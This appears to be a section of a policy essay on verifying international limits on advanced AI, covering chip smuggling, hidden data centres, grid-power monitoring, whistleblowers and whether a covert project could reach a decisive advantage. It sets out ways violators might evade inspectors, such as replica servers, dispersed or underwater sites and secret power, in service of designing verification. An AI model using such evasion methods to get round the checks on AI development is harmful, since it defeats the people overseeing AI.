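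### Secrets that nobody has found

People know about these violations because someone eventually exposed them. Any programme that stayed secret is missing from the record, which makes bans look more effective than they are. If outsiders had a 5 per cent chance of exposing a hidden programme in any year, 42 per cent of such programmes would still be secret after 17 years, roughly the time from the convention's signing to Pasechnik's defection.

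South Africa shows that something as large as a nuclear arsenal can be built in secret. It built six bombs in the 1980s, before it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and dismantled them before its president disclosed them in 1993. Other governments had suspected a programme, but learned the details because South Africa chose to reveal them.

The known cases also overrepresent people who were careless or talkative, like He Jiankui. But some successes are hard to conceal. A nuclear test shakes the ground, and a country that used a superintelligence to gain power would presumably reveal that it had one, although by then it would be too late to stop it.

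AI could make covert programmes easier or harder to discover. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) simulates a contest between technologies that help governments hide a weapons programme and technologies that help others find it. If AI improves the hiding technologies faster, covert programmes become more likely to succeed. The simulation can't establish which will improve faster, but it gives a reason not to assume that a detection rate from the 1990s still holds.

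### Smuggled chips

For now, hidden AI development at a dangerous scale is more like a nuclear programme than gene editing, because it needs rare equipment and a lot of power. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) gives three reasons for inspecting computing power: advanced AI needs it, outsiders can detect it, and suppliers can withhold it, whereas anyone can copy an algorithm. The American restrictions on selling AI chips to China, which began in October 2022, are a large test of whether suppliers can withhold computing power.

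Export controls on AI chips have worked poorly. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had taken chips equal to 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That is about 3 per cent of the world's AI computing power. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the country's total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including computers that Chinese companies rent abroad.

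Epoch AI reached its estimate in two ways. One started from chips that had reportedly left legal supply chains, and gave a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents. The other started from the number of sellers in China's grey market and how much each sold, and gave 700,000. The rough agreement is encouraging, but both figures depend on a guess about how much smuggling goes undetected. For the first, Epoch AI assumed that the authorities and reporters had detected between 10 and 80 per cent, a range partly based on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Publicly alleged cases alone add up to almost 300,000.

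If someone could connect 660,000 H100s, the chips would complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in four or five days. They are spread among many buyers, but anyone planning a ban still has to take a leak of this size seriously.

Smugglers have allegedly deceived inspectors as well. PBS News' *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026) reports that an indictment unsealed on 8 December accuses a Chinese electronics executive of conspiring to send servers to China on behalf of Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore. The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reports that the smugglers allegedly used replica servers to pass American inspections after shipping the real ones. Prosecutors also say that some customers had ties to the Chinese military. No court has yet ruled on these charges, but they suggest that inspectors should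 test chips by having them perform a calculation, instead of counting servers. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, proposes requiring foreign owners to prove periodically that their chips are not in China before they can import more.

The export restrictions are in one respect harder to enforce than a treaty would be, because China has not agreed to them and selling the smuggled chips there is legal. If China had signed a treaty, its police would be responsible for stopping the trade. But that would not help if the Chinese government itself wanted the chips for a secret project, just as Soviet police did nothing to stop Biopreparat.

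### Finding a secret data centre

A violator also needs somewhere to run the chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how small a data centre would have to be for inspectors to be unable to find it. The table combines its findings with the time each site would take to perform 10^26 FLOP at the H100 speed assumed earlier.

| H100-equivalents | Power for the chips | What an outsider could notice | Time to perform 10^26 FLOP |
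|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 100 MW | Very large cooling and power systems | 1 month |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling equipment unusual for a building of its size | 10 months |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Cooling equipment like a hospital's or a supermarket's | 8 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Almost nothing, since it fits in a 12-metre container | 80 years |

Satellites can find most sites of 10,000 chips or more if nobody tries to hide them. In the study that Koopmanschap and Barten rely on, a program that classified satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four of the smaller ones. In 2026, a site small enough to escape notice is too slow to train a dangerous model in a useful time, since a site with 1,000 chips would need eight years. If the computing needed for such a model fell tenfold in a year, the same site could train one in ten months.

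Deliberate concealment makes the task harder. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could not rule out a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, which could finish the run in less than a year. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds that existing methods would have difficulty detecting underwater sites and training spread over many small sites. A government might also generate the electricity secretly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts, and notes that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can supply that much.

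Inspectors can also look for missing chips. Researchers at Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for. That gives a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster, but the limit is high enough to be worrying.

Monitoring the electricity grid is another way to search. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculates that even 16 H100s with their cooling use as much power as about 20 American households, day and night. Few businesses draw power so steadily, so a small site with its own meter would stand out. A site inside a larger business would be harder to spot, and inspectors would have to visit many possible hosts. In many of his scenarios this would take about 30,000 inspections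 a year, roughly as many as America's workplace-safety agency carries out.

The electricity company in British Columbia has done something similar. It compared the power entering parts of its network with the power its meters recorded, and found cannabis growers who were stealing the difference. Parshall estimates that there were about 4,000 sites at the peak, each using roughly as much power as 16 H100s, and reports that the company reduced the theft by more than 80 per cent. This is an encouraging precedent for catching private violators, but it is much less useful against a government that controls its own electricity company and can falsify the records. Parshall also leaves out sites that generate their own power.

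Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* is more optimistic, and finds that countries could verify rules on data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. This is plausible for declared data centres, but hidden ones are the weak point, as hidden sites were for nuclear inspectors in Iraq.

Governments would still have to decide how much doubt to accept. According to an article in War on the Rocks, Soviet and American negotiators failed to agree on enough inspections for a complete ban on nuclear tests in 1963, so their treaty left out underground explosions. The two countries then carried out well over a thousand underground tests. The ban moved testing underground, but it still did some good because it removed most of the radioactive fallout.

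### People who might talk

A hidden project also needs staff, any of whom could expose it. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* argues that training spread across tens of thousands of small sites would need technicians to visit every site, and that somebody would eventually report it.

The formula for leaks supports this if people are fairly willing to talk. If each of 1,000 staff has a 0.5 per cent chance of reporting the project in a given year, the chance that at least one does so that year is over 99 per cent. The Soviet case suggests a much lower rate for a closed state. If its programme averaged 20,000 workers over 15 years, it produced one senior defector in 300,000 worker-years. At that rate, a secret AI project with 1,000 people would have less than a 2 per cent chance of producing one within five years.

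Soviet workers had little freedom to travel, faced severe penalties and often knew only their own part of the programme. Employees of an American company can phone a journalist, so whistleblowers are a much better safeguard against companies than against authoritarian governments. Whistleblowers will also become less useful as AI agents take over more of the research, because a hidden project will need fewer people.

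### Whether the hidden project would win

In *Plan A*, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, the United States and China inspect each other's data centres and raise a shared limit on AI's abilities in stages. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the group expects that the two countries could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips. It calculates that a secret project using the other 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to bring about an intelligence explosion and gain a decisive advantage.

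With 1.5 per cent of today's 20.2 million chips, the hidden project would have about 300,000. Those could perform 10^26 FLOP in under ten days, so the project could easily break the proposed limits on training. The estimate of a decade must therefore depend on the assumption that an intelligence explosion needs far more computing power than one large training run, mostly for experiments. Researchers disagree about whether it does, which is also why they disagree about the speed of self-improvement. If AI workers can largely replace experiments, a decade is too long an estimate.

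Plan A also protects defenders by letting lawful AI keep improving. In an interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox, the group's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, said that a covert project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the computing power of newly sold AI chips was growing 2.5-fold a year. If the total stock grew as fast, the share held in a hidden stock of fixed size would fall from 1.5 per cent to about 0.1 per cent in three years.

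Under a complete halt, lawful laboratories would stop advancing, and even a slow hidden project could eventually overtake them. Kurzweil's third claim is therefore more serious for a long halt than for limits that rise over time. But rising limits would allow a larger stock of lawful chips, which would make a race faster if the agreement collapsed.

A hidden project could also build on open models, whose published copies nobody can recall. Scher and colleagues note that two of the stronger open models of 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, took about four and five times as much computing power to train, respectively, as their proposed treaty would allow. A group that could never have trained such a model can still modify one, and the treaty's limit on further training would be hard to enforce on a few chips in a private building.

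If the ban lets defenders keep the same models, however, outlaws would not have the monopoly that Kurzweil predicted. The MIRI draft would let a hospital's security team keep a model that finds holes in its network. Under the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, the team would probably have to delete it, while criminals could keep their copies.
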